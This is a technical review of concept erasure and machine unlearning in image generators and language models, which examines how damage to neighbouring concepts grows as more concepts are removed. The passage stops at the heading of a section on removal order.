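# Measuring collateral damage as the number of prohibited concepts grows

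## What it means to remove a concept, and how other losses are counted

Concept erasure removes a chosen subject, such as a celebrity's face, an artist's style or a kind of object, from a trained image generator. Unlearning is the broader term for removing specified knowledge or abilities from any trained model. In language models, the usual targets are private facts, copyrighted text and hazardous biological knowledge. Developers edit models this way because retraining a large model without the unwanted material costs too much. The edits can also weaken abilities that were not targets. This loss is called collateral damage, and it becomes a more pressing problem as the number of removals grows from one to as many as a thousand.

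Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, erased nine kinds of bird, part of a list of 30 objects, from Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly released image generator. The nine were: ostrich, bald eagle, African grey parrot, peacock, great grey owl, sulphur-crested cockatoo, jay, macaw and spoonbill. The model had to keep ten other birds, including the toucan, hummingbird and black stork. After the edit, it should no longer produce a macaw when prompted for one, but should still produce toucans as well as before. A prompt for just "bird" should presumably still produce a bird, but the original model learned what birds look like partly from macaws and jays, and several existing methods damage the general category as the list grows.

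The macaw is a target concept here, one the developers want to remove. The toucan is a neighbour, a concept that should stay but is close to a target in meaning, appearance or internal representation. "Bird" is the supertype, the broader category that contains the target.

The tester decides which concepts belong to the target and which are neighbours that should survive. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erase "cat" and expect "kitten" and "tabby" to be erased too, but "tiger" and "cheetah" to survive. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, list "kitten" among the neighbours of "cat", so a model that loses "kitten" along with "cat" passes the first test but fails the second.

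Researchers usually sort their test items into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, point out that the retain set for a language model tends to come from a generic exam such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Such an exam has few questions close to any particular target. A model made to forget anthrax could also lose much of its knowledge of immunology, and its exam score would drop only slightly.

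### How developers change a trained model

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of perhaps 50 steps until a picture is left. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors called embeddings. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network then connect each region of the emerging picture with the relevant words. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) explain in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* that the picture supplies "queries", and two weight matrices turn the word embeddings into "keys" and "values" that the queries can match. Much of concept erasure consists of changing these two matrices.

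Fine-tuning resumes training with a new objective. Erased Stable Diffusion, an early method on which many others build, pushes the network's output for "Van Gogh" toward what it would produce with no prompt at all. The language-model counterpart is gradient ascent. Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set. Nothing in that procedure stops it from going too far, and general ability can collapse. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of language-model unlearning, describe the common remedy, which is a second term in the objective:

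total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retaining loss

The retaining loss rises when the model performs worse on the retain set or when its outputs there diverge from the original model's. λ is the weight on this loss.

Closed-form editing replaces the training loop with a single calculation. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, write out the standard version before criticising it. Let W be one of the cross-attention matrices and Δ the change to it. T holds the embeddings of the targets. A holds the embeddings of their anchors, which are acceptable stand-ins, such as "bird" for "macaw". R holds the embeddings of the concepts to keep. The method chooses the Δ that minimises

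‖(W + Δ)T − WA‖² + ‖(W + Δ)R − WR‖²

The first term moves each target's output toward its anchor's original output, and the second penalises any change in the outputs of the retained concepts. Both terms are sums of squares, so the best Δ has a closed-form solution. If "macaw" and "toucan" have nearly the same embedding, no Δ of modest size can change the output for one and leave the other unchanged, so the solution is a compromise between the two terms. Each further target adds another mapping that the same matrix has to fit.

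Small adapters are a few extra weights trained while the original weights stay frozen. The common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. With one adapter per concept, storage grows in proportion to the number of concepts. Tu and colleagues train one adapter per supertype, so the nine birds share one set of added weights.

Run-time interventions leave the model's weights unchanged and use extra software to alter the prompt's embeddings, the guidance or the internal activations as the model generates an image. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) treats the unchanged base generator as an advantage in deployment. It is also a weakness, because anyone with a copy of the model can switch the extra software off. These methods can still damage neighbouring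 concepts. Wang and colleagues found that some erased the target strongly but badly damaged its neighbours, while others did little damage but failed to keep the target from reappearing.

Most of these methods have equivalents for language models. Developers can attach a plug-in module to a frozen model, put instructions or examples into the prompt, or adjust the output probabilities. Knowledge editing, which is closely related to unlearning, changes a single stored fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, without retraining the model.

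### Removal, refusal and filtering

A filter checks the prompt or the finished output and blocks what it detects as prohibited, leaving the model itself unchanged. It therefore harms neighbouring concepts only when it misclassifies them, such as a toucan as a macaw. Xie and colleagues note that users can get around such filters.

Refusal is a behaviour of the model itself, which developers fine-tune to decline or answer "I don't know" when a prompt touches the forbidden subject. The knowledge may remain in the weights, whereas removal is meant to eliminate it. Ren and colleagues base their whole classification on this difference in aim, placing gradient ascent under removal and refusal training under suppression. They add that many methods designed to remove knowledge seem to suppress it in practice.

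Image generators pose the same problem. A model with the concept "dog" erased still draws a competent picture of something else when asked for a dog, so a tester who sees no dog may conclude that the concept is gone. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes models that steer away from a concept from models that can no longer draw it. One of its tests searches for an input embedding that brings the concept back. After erasure by gradient ascent, a classifier found the concept in 0.6% of images, both from ordinary prompts and after the search. After a closed-form edit, the rate rose from 4.4% with ordinary prompts to 71.2% after the search, which shows that the edit had mostly broken the link between the word and the image.

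Erasure strength is how completely the target concept has been removed, including for indirect prompts. The simplest measure captures only part of this. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) defines an erasure rate as the share of images, generated without any attack, in which a detector does not find the target. Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the chance of the target appearing to stay below a small bound for every prompt. If the target is horses, that includes prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack", which tends to produce a horse without mentioning one.

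Collateral damage figures mean little unless they are reported with erasure strength. If a method does little more than disconnect the word "macaw", it will leave toucans intact, but the model will still produce macaws under any other description. Long lists make this problem worse because a method may erase each of a hundred targets less thoroughly than it would erase one, which makes its collateral damage look smaller than it should.

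### The usual measures

Five measures recur across the literature.

- Classifier accuracy on generated images: a separate image classifier labels the pictures, and the score is the share that it recognises as what the prompt asked for.
- CLIP score: a model called CLIP places texts and images in one space, and the score is the similarity between a picture and its prompt.
- FID, or Fréchet inception distance: a comparison of the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of reference images, where lower is better.
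- Multiple-choice accuracy: the share of questions that a language model answers correctly, with 25% as the result of guessing among four options.
- Perplexity ratio: perplexity expresses how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the ratio divides the value after the edit by the value before, so that 1 means no change and higher is worse.

These scales are not interchangeable, and some hardly register the damage in question. Tu and colleagues compute FID on 10,000 image captions they chose as the least related to any target. That is a sensible check on overall quality, but it cannot show what happened to the toucan. CLIP scores move within a narrow band. One method in the same tests left none of the retained objects or celebrities recognisable to the classifiers, yet it still scored 22.3 on the supertypes, against 26.1 for the best method. A two-point drop is therefore serious in CLIP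 score but close to noise in a classifier test with eight pictures per concept.

In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) require that erasure leave no trace of the target, keep neighbours close to what the original model produced, and keep unrelated images indistinguishable from the original's. Comparing with the original model is standard, but Ren and colleagues define perfect unlearning as matching a model trained from the start without the forget set. A generator that had never seen the nine birds might also draw toucans slightly worse, because it had fewer birds to learn from. Few developers can afford to train such a model, so they compare with the original instead, and a little of the damage they measure may be loss that no method could avoid.

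### Loss after N removals

The quantity to follow is the mean loss on concepts at distance d after N removals:

L(d, N) = average, over concepts at distance d, of (score before any removal − score after N removals)

Distance can be measured by the number of steps in a taxonomy or the similarity between embeddings. With several targets, it is measured to the nearest one. Rinberg and colleagues define the corresponding curve over distance for a single intervention, and the number of prohibited concepts, N, adds a second axis.

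A loss of 10 points after ten removals may be large or small, depending on how much loss each removal causes alone. The additive baseline is the sum of those separate losses. To find it, a tester removes each target from a fresh copy of the original model, measures the loss on the same neighbour each time, and adds up the results. If each of ten removals, done alone, lowers the neighbour's score by 1 point, the additive baseline is 10 points.

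| Growth | Loss after 1 removal | Loss after 10 removals | Average per removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Faster than additive | 1 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Saturating | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |

Suppose the losses from ten removals, each measured separately, sum to 10 points. If all ten together also produce a 10-point loss, growth is additive, meaning that the removals do not affect one another's side effects. If the total is 16 points, doing them together or in succession has added 6 points. Saturation at 4 points would fit repeated damage to the same shared feature, with later removals causing little further damage.

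The shape of a curve of loss against N does not show whether losses are additive. Suppose removing any one of the first five targets alone lowers the neighbour's score by 1 point, and removing any one of the next five, which happen to be more similar to it, lowers it by 2. The separate losses sum to 15, so a measured loss of 15 after removing all ten is exactly additive, even though the curve steepens halfway along. Showing this requires measuring the loss from each target alone, which takes many extra edits.

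A floor on the scale can mislead in the opposite direction. A language model that starts at 60% on four-option questions can lose only 35 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing. If fifty removals would each lower accuracy by 1 point on their own, the measured loss from all fifty has to level off well short of 50 points, whatever happens inside the model. Perplexity has no such limit and can keep rising long after multiple-choice accuracy has fallen to chance.

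### Four meanings of "more concepts"

In joint removal, the developer removes all the target concepts in one update. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) removes ten objects at once from the image model Z-Image and gives each an explicit replacement: banana becomes apple, umbrella becomes sword and wine becomes milk. Sun and colleagues fit 100 targets into a single closed-form edit that takes 4.3 seconds. Because the method handles all the targets together, it can trade one demand off against another.

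Sequential removal handles requests that arrive over time, such as requests to erase personal data under European data-protection law. According to *ICCU* (2026), developers collect requests for a while and process them in rounds, each of which may cover several topics. The paper also requires that the order of requests not affect the final model, and that a new removal neither restore an old target nor erode general ability. These requirements are hard to meet. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that a single removal hardly affects a language model, while 25 in succession cause a rapid decline.

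The number of domains can grow too. A list of twenty objects and a list of ten objects and ten celebrities both have N = 20, but the second covers two domains. Tu and colleagues vary N and the number of domains separately, so they can test whether erasing faces harms the drawing of objects. A mixed list has fewer targets close to any given neighbour, but it covers more of the model's abilities.

Finally, a single prompt can name several targets. *DyME* (2025) separates this number from the number of concepts a model has learned to suppress, and varies each while keeping the other low. The distinction is easy to miss in a table of results. *DyME*'s multi-target test counts an image as a failure if even one target appears. If each target appears 5% of the time, independently of the others, a prompt that names five will fail about 23% of the time. The model is the same, and the higher failure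 rate has no bearing on collateral damage. An exception is any method that switches on a separate edit for each target it detects in the prompt, because naming more targets then means more edits are applied to the image. Shi and colleagues' method and *DyME*'s own both work this way.

### Three views of where the damage comes from

Researchers disagree about what causes the damage, and therefore about how it should change as the list of prohibited concepts grows. Wang and colleagues attribute it to shared representations, arguing that a target and its neighbours occupy overlapping regions of the model's internal activity, so no method can remove the target thoroughly without damaging the neighbours. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) emphasises interference between removals. It reports that a language model lost more ability when five unlearning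 tasks were done in sequence than when the same tasks were done independently, at comparable levels of forgetting. Sun and colleagues and *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attribute the damage to the methods, arguing that current edits disturb more of the model than erasure requires and that a better-designed edit could protect the rest.

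## The view that shared representations make damage unavoidable

A neural network represents far more concepts than it has separate internal features, so related concepts share some of them. On this view, no editing method can avoid disturbing the shared features.

The simplest case has an exact answer. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, treat two features, A and B, as directions in a network's internal space. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them. A linear edit that erases B completely and leaves A untouched must stretch some vector in that space by a factor of at least

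1 / √(1 − c²)

For unrelated features, c is 0 and the factor is 1, so separating them requires nothing extra. The factor rises to 2.3 at c = 0.9 and 7.1 at c = 0.99. If the two directions are identical or exactly opposite, no edit can separate them.

They also trained small networks in which A and B pointed in opposite directions. Removing B's direction more than doubled the error on A. Silencing only B's output left A unharmed but hid B without removing it. Restoring one saved number, the bias on B's output, raised the network's score for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues argue that removing a concept from an image generator likewise either damages neighbouring concepts or leaves the target recoverable.

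### The entanglement coefficient

A prompt for a donkey in a field shares most of its context with a prompt for a horse in a field. Wang and colleagues look for the resulting overlap at one cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion v1.4, halfway through 50 denoising steps. Averaging the layer's output over the picture gives one vector, called an activation, for each prompt. The activation region of "horse" is the set of activations from all prompts whose images contain a horse. They enlarge every region by a fixed distance and define the target's entanglement coefficient, κ, as

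κ = volume of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover ÷ total volume of the target's region

A κ of 0 means that the target shares nothing, and a κ of 1 means that it shares everything.

The paper estimates κ from samples because nobody can compute these volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions. It runs 50 prompt templates for the target, ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated controls, then keeps the candidates whose average activation is closest to the target's. The estimate is the share of the target's samples that are at least as close to some neighbour's sample as two typical samples of the target are to each other. Dog scored 0.89, bear 0.82, horse 0.81, cat 0.77 and castle 0.27. The number of neighbours does not explain castle's low score, because castle has six and horse has seven.

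The ranking is more stable than the κ values, although castle scored slightly above cat at one of the five other layers tested. Castle's κ is 0.77 at step 10 and 0.20 at step 40.

### The bound and its proof

The theorem connects two quantities. ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still produces the target. γ is a ceiling on how far the edit moves activations for non-target prompts, on average. There are two assumptions:

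- Smoothness: moving an activation by a distance d changes the probability that a given concept appears by at most L × d, for some constant L.
- Minimum displacement: an edit that achieves ε must move every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ, which is greater than zero.

The proof then takes three steps.

1. Before the edit, a prompt in the target's region produced the target with probability 1. Afterwards the probability is at most ε. It has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so by smoothness the activation has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
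2. Other concepts' regions cover a fraction κ of the target's region. Non-target prompts that land in this shared part must move by the same minimum distance. If at least a fraction κ of all non-target prompts land there, the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.
3. γ is a ceiling on that average, so γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

If erasure is perfect (ε = 0) and there is any overlap, γ cannot be zero. The argument does not depend on how the developer made the edit, so it would apply to fine-tuning, closed-form edits and run-time interventions.

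Wang and colleagues varied prompts in the unedited model and found that L = 0.174 covered every case. At ε = 0.05, target activations must then move by at least 5.5 units. Six methods that erased "horse" moved them by roughly 6 to 16 units. The corresponding minimum average movement for non-target prompts would be 1.5 units for "castle" and 4.9 for "dog".

### What the proof leaves open

Step 2 treats κ, a share of the target's region, as a share of the non-target prompts that the theorem averages over. Wang and colleagues justify this in an appendix by assuming that at least a fraction κ of non-target prompts land in the shared part, a condition they call mass-volume regularity. They say it holds when prompts spread roughly evenly over each concept's region. But an even spread gives a different fraction, the share of the *other* concepts' regions that the overlap takes up.

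Suppose a model knows 1,000 non-target concepts and seven of them overlap with "horse". Even if every prompt for those seven landed in the shared part, they would make up only 0.7% of non-target prompts, whereas κ for horse is 0.81. Averaging over just the seven neighbours helps, but size still matters. If the donkey region is four times as large as the horse region and covers 80% of it, only 20% of evenly spread donkey prompts fall in the overlap. The bound should use the share of a neighbour's own prompts that land in the target's region. Using this share lowers the floor, often by a lot, but the floor stays above zero as long as some of those prompts land in the target's region.

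Enlarging the regions depends on another, unstated assumption. Under the smoothness condition, a donkey prompt that never yields a horse must lie at least 1/L away from any prompt that always does, so the regions of pure horse prompts and pure donkey prompts overlap only after enlargement. Robust erasure requires the horse prompts to move, but does not by itself require nearby donkey prompts to move. The proof infers that they do from the continuity of the displacement. This amounts to assuming that no edit can move the horse prompts while leaving nearby donkey prompts in place, which anyone who blames the methods for the damage would deny.

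Finally, γ measures movement rather than damage. L sets an upper limit on how much the output can change when an activation moves a given distance, but no lower limit. A donkey activation could move a long way and still produce a good donkey. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why damage should follow overlap. Experiments are needed to show whether it does, and how strongly.

### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion

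Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on five main targets. A CLIP-based classifier labelled each image with one of 65 concepts. The table shows averages over the five targets for seven methods that cover the range. For prompts that name the target, erasure is the percentage of images that the classifier did not label as the target. Neighbour preservation is the classifier's accuracy on neighbours after the edit, as a percentage of its accuracy before.

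| Method | Type | Erasure | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | Run-time intervention | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning of selected neurons | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| CPE | Fine-tuning of added gates | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| SLD | Run-time intervention | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 99.8 | 18.0 |

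None of the thirteen methods averages both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbour preservation, including TRUST and CPE, whose designers set out to protect other concepts. Methods that preserve neighbours tend to erase the target incompletely. After SEOT, 24.5% of images from indirect prompts still showed the target, compared with 58.7% in the unedited model. The damage is mostly limited to neighbouring concepts, as twelve of the thirteen methods kept more than 85% of the original accuracy on unrelated controls such as cactus and melon.

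Some methods succeeded on individual targets. On castle, SEOT scored 98.0 for erasure and 98.2 for preservation, and AdvUnlearn, another method that trains against adversarial prompts, scored 100 and 83.1. ESD passed both marks on snake, one of five extra targets. Castle and snake have the lowest κ of all ten targets. In Wang and colleagues' per-target results, no method passed both marks on any target with a κ of 0.52 or more. This fits the theory well, but "no method escapes the trade-off" is true only of the averages.

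STEREO's neighbour preservation falls steadily as κ rises: 31.96 on castle, 27.60 on cat, 14.71 on horse, 13.75 on bear and 1.81 on dog. But STEREO also damages unrelated concepts. Erasing "horse" left only 27% of the accuracy on unrelated controls. AdvUnlearn is more persuasive evidence because its preservation scores also fall across the same five targets, from 83.1 to 72.4, 71.4, 67.4 and 63.1, while erasure stays at 96 or above and the controls are almost untouched.

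Four of those five targets are animals with κ between 0.77 and 0.89, so much of the trend depends on castle. The extra targets (snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car) were meant to fill the middle of the range. Averaged over four methods, preservation fell from 65.0 on snake (κ 0.37) to 58.8 on car (κ 0.83). The order is as predicted, but the slope is shallow, since κ more than doubled while the loss grew only from 35 points to 41. Uneven erasure may flatten the slope, since ESD removed the snake from 97.9% of images but the car from only 60.5%.

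Direct measurements of movement fit the theory better. STEREO moved neighbour activations by 75.9 units when it erased castle and by 257.0 when it erased dog, almost exactly in proportion to κ. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that STEREO operates at the theoretical minimum. Yet they also attribute its heavy losses on castle to far more damage than the minimum requires, which is hard to reconcile with the first account. The proportional pattern does not show which account is right, because they chose L to make the bound match the data.

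They then tried ESD on two newer generators. On SDXL, preservation again fell as κ rose, from 90.9 for cat to 85.0 for castle and 77.1 for dog, although this is one method on three targets. Castle's κ was 0.72 there, against 0.27 on the older model, so a developer cannot reuse an estimate from one model on another. On FLUX, which has no comparable cross-attention layer, a substitute measure of κ was close to 1 even for "airplane" and "teapot", which makes it useless. ESD still cut preservation to between 35.6 and 40.5 on the three targets and left unrelated controls above 95. Castle's neighbours were damaged almost as much as dog's. The FLUX result shows that local damage recurs in a newer design, but not that overlap causes the damage. All the targets in these tests were objects, and nobody has yet checked whether κ predicts the damage from erasing a celebrity's face or an artist's style.

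### Changing the amount of sharing

A correlation between overlap and damage could have other causes, since dogs and castles differ in many ways. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia and routed what the models learned from biology articles into a small reserved set of weights, for a share of the training that ranged from none to all. The more routing they used, the further the model's representations of biology were from those of other topics.

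They then made all six models unlearn biology and compared the harm to other topics at the same level of forgetting. With two of the three unlearning methods, the ordinary model lost about four times as much as the most separated models. With the third, it lost about 1.3 times as much, and the error margins overlapped. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, the topics closest to biology, the difference was again fourfold with one method, but the models showed no clear order with another.

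Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the routing may have changed more than the degree of sharing. Their result is still the best evidence that sharing causes damage rather than merely accompanying it. But it also weakens the claim that damage is unavoidable, because a developer who plans for removals before training can reduce the sharing, although someone editing a finished model cannot.

### Why similar examples suffer more

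Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work out how the damage travels in a much simpler model. Their yardstick is a model retrained without the deleted data, so they count only losses that retraining would have avoided. In linear regression, a prediction is a weighted sum of an example's features. Gradient ascent on a deleted example x_f makes the model's error on it larger at every step. Each step also shifts the prediction for a kept example x_q, by an amount proportional to the inner product of the two. Squaring the error squares that factor, which gives

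excess loss on x_q ≈ ⟨x_q, x_f⟩² × a constant that is the same for every kept example

If all feature vectors have length 1, a kept example whose cosine similarity to the deleted example is 0.9 has nine times the excess loss of one whose similarity is 0.3.

Dolgova and Stich saw a similar effect in an image classifier after deleting half of the training images of couches and applying gradient ascent. Overall test accuracy was 2.5 points lower than the retrained model's, but accuracy on test images of couches was 18.6 points lower. In their analysis, fine-tuning on the kept data restores performance on that data, but not necessarily on new examples that resemble the deleted ones.

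This account explains how particular methods do harm, but it does not prove that every method must. Replacing gradient ascent with softer targets, taken from a small model trained on kept images near the deleted ones, shrank the gap on couches to 6.6 points and brought the forgetting closer to that of the retrained model.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, derive a condition that applies to every possible small update. They limit the length of a step and require it to raise the loss on the forget set by a set amount. Let q be that amount as a fraction of the most that a step of this length could achieve. Their threshold, rewritten as an angle, is that a step must harm the retain set exactly when

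cosine between the forget and retain gradients > √(1 − q²)

A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Whether removing a prohibited concept must harm a retained one depends on how similar their gradients are and how much forgetting the developer demands per step. If the developer demands half of the greatest possible forgetting, harm is unavoidable only when the cosine between the gradients exceeds 0.87. The threshold rises to 0.995 for a tenth and falls to 0.44 for nine tenths.

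Patience is only a partial remedy. The condition covers one step at a time and assumes the loss changes linearly over that step. In an image-classification test, Chen and colleagues found that the two gradients conflicted more as unlearning went on, leaving fewer harmless steps. The retain gradient is also an average over everything the model should keep, so a step can leave the average loss unchanged while making the model worse on toucans and better on trucks.

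### From one target to many

The κ theorem covers a single target. The following example illustrates what it suggests for a list of targets, but no one has proved this extension. Suppose each of ten targets has a region that covers 10% of a neighbour's region. If all ten cover the same patch, the total stays at 10%. If the patches are placed independently of one another, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the neighbour's region is left uncovered, so together they cover about 65%. The total reaches 100%, the sum of the separate shares, only if the patches never overlap. Coverage cannot exceed that sum, so if damage depended on coverage alone, the minimum damage would grow additively at most, and usually more slowly.

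The samples from Wang and colleagues contain both patterns, though they show neighbours covering a target and not the reverse. Mare alone covers 78% of the horse region, pony 72% and stallion 66%. Horse's seven neighbours would cover more than 99% together if their coverage were independent, but they cover 81%, so they mostly cover the same parts of the region. Castle's six neighbours cover 5 to 12% each and 27% together, more than twice as much as any one alone. By this reasoning, a list of horse-like targets should do most of its damage with the first few, while a list of distinct kinds of building should keep adding damage as it grows.

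*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a similar limit, from information theory, on erasing an attribute such as gender from stored representations of data. Once the attribute A is perfectly erased from a representation X, the most information that can remain is H(X|A), the uncertainty left in X when A is known. If A stands for a list of attributes, the unavoidable loss is the information in the list taken together. Erasing two independent yes-or-no attributes with even odds therefore removes two bits, but erasing two that always agree removes only one. In a synthetic test, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) likewise found that erasure degraded only the component of the data that depended on the erased concept, and did so more as the dependence grew.

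In linear models, deleting examples together can do far more damage than deleting them separately. Dolgova and Stich show that the damage to a kept example depends on how much of it lies in the space that the deleted examples span together. Take a kept example (0, 1) and two deleted examples, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Suppose unlearning raises the model's output on one deleted example by 1 and lowers it on the other by 1. Done separately, with the smallest change to the weights each time, these edits shift the output on the kept example by about 0.1 each. A single set of weights that makes both changes shifts it by 10. The case is extreme, since two targets that similar would normally move the same way and their effects would largely cancel. But it shows that shared representations do not guarantee saturation.

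Extending the theorem to N targets would require several further results. κ would have to be replaced by the share of each neighbour's own prompts that fall inside at least one target's region, and a proof would have to show that erasure moves those prompts. Even then, the existing argument gives the same minimum movement, (1 − ε)/L, however many targets cover a point. It could show that damage spreads to more of a neighbour's prompts as the list grows, but not that the damage to each prompt gets worse. Showing that would require proof that the movements caused by different targets accumulate rather than coincide or cancel. If targets are removed sequentially, each edit changes the model, so the regions and the value of L measured at the start may no longer apply. Predicting lost ability would also require a lower limit on how much worse a neighbour's images become when its activations move.

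## The view that removals interfere with one another

Continual learning is the training of one model on a series of tasks. Since the late 1980s, researchers in that field have asked whether the changes from successive updates add up, overlap or cancel out. They usually answer that each update disturbs what earlier training and updates left in the weights. If removals behave the same way, a model's state after a hundred of them depends on their number and order as well as on which concepts are removed.

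### Catastrophic interference

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on the matching sums for two. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to 1% after five more. After 15 rounds the network could not answer any of the old sums.

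McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. People also forget old material as they learn new material, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned two conflicting lists when it was trained on both together, but lost the first when it was trained on one after the other, so lack of room was not the cause. French traces the problem to storing everything in a single set of weights, which also allows a network to generalise. Training on the new sums adjusts those weights to produce the new answers without checking whether the old answers are still right.

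According to French's review, networks that seemed to have lost the old material completely could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases where they could not. A neighbour that disappears after an edit may likewise be easy to restore. Pre-training also helped, since networks that had first learned a random sample from a highly regular domain did not forget catastrophically when they learned more of it. This may partly explain why one removal often does little visible harm to a large pre-trained model, although a removal, unlike a new fact, goes against the regularities the model has learned.

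*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage feature by feature. In its simplified network, a feature that the new task never activates stays the same, unless training also shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The damage is worst when both tasks use a feature but need opposite outputs from it. Removing a target that shares features with a neighbour comes close to this case. For example, removing macaws trains the model not to draw a macaw in response to the large-beak feature, which it also needs for drawing toucans.

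Their model also suggests why the number of updates could itself matter. In a layer with m dimensions, training one readout (a direction along which later layers extract information) leaves m − 1 dimensions where a feature can remain unaffected. Training p readouts at once may leave only m − p. If each removal acts like another readout, a longer list of prohibited concepts would leave fewer of these dimensions. Masip and colleagues studied the learning of new tasks, so applying their model to removal is an inference.

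### An illustration: removals from a linear memory

A linear memory is a single matrix W that returns the output Wk for each key k, a vector that stands for a concept. The cross-attention matrices that developers edit in image generators work this way. Let all keys have length 1, and suppose that removing target i means shifting the output for its key, kᵢ, by δᵢ. The smallest change to W that achieves this also shifts the output for a neighbour's key k by δᵢ times the cosine between kᵢ and k. If a developer calculates N such changes separately and adds them, the neighbour's output shifts by

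(k₁·k)δ₁ + (k₂·k)δ₂ + … + (k_N·k)δ_N

The following numbers illustrate this formula and are not measurements of any real model.

If the keys are unrelated and point in random directions in a space of d dimensions, the cosines are about 1/√d in size and as often negative as positive. If the shifts are also independent and equal in size, they partly cancel, and the typical disturbance to the neighbour from N removals is √(N/d) times the size of one shift. With d = 768, the size of the word embeddings in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a hundred removals typically disturb the neighbour by about 0.36 times the size of one shift.

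Now suppose that the targets are related, with a cosine of 0.3 to one another and to the neighbour, and that all need the same shift. The disturbances now point the same way, and adding the separate changes moves the neighbour by 0.3N shifts. A joint least-squares solution, which finds the smallest single change that shifts every target by exactly the right amount, moves it by

0.3N / (0.7 + 0.3N)

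A third option is to remove the targets one after another, with each edit adding only the part of the shift that earlier edits have not caused. After N removals, the neighbour has moved by 1 − 0.7ᴺ.

| Targets removed | Unrelated, changes added | Related, changes added | Related, one after another with correction | Related, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
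| 100 | 0.36 | 30.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Related removals do more harm because each one pushes the neighbour in the same direction, and they also push one another. When the developer simply adds ten separate changes, every target moves by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 shifts, although it needed only one. Joint removal accounts for this overlap and scales the whole change down by 3.7, which reduces the neighbour's disturbance from 3.00 to 0.81. As the list grows, the joint solution relies more and more on what the targets have in common. The neighbour shares this, so its disturbance saturates at 0.98, which means it moves almost as far as the targets do and is nearly removed as well.

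The runaway growth in the third column comes from adding changes that were computed independently, as might happen if a developer made every edit on the original model and then merged them. Sequential removal with correction also saturates, though sooner than joint removal. It disturbs the first target more, moving it by 1.67 shifts after ten removals, because later edits keep pushing it.

How the damage compares with the additive baseline depends on how much ability the model loses for a given disturbance. If the loss is proportional to the square of the disturbance, the damage from unrelated removals is exactly additive, but ten related changes that the developer simply adds together do a hundred times the damage of one, rather than ten times. If pictures of toucans look fine until the disturbance passes 0.3 of a shift, the first 69 or so unrelated removals will seem harmless. A sudden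 decline late in a sequence therefore does not prove that the later removals were more disruptive than the earlier ones.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived a sum of the same form to explain why language models break down after many successive edits. Instead of using the plain cosine, they measure overlap after rescaling the keys according to how the model's stored keys vary. They write that interference grows linearly with the number of edits. But the overlaps they measured average zero, and if overlaps and shifts are independent, the total grows only as √N. Linear growth needs a consistent direction, as with the related birds. The measured overlaps cluster tightly around zero with a few large exceptions, so most pairs of facts should barely affect each other while a few interfere strongly. Overlaps were smaller in larger models.

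Their derivation also shows that the earliest edits accumulate disturbances from all the later ones, while the last edit is undisturbed. A long sequence of removals could therefore weaken the first removals as well as damage neighbouring concepts. Real networks are less predictable, because an edit in one layer changes the keys that reach the next. Masip and colleagues suspect that these changes compound with depth.

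### Whether order matters

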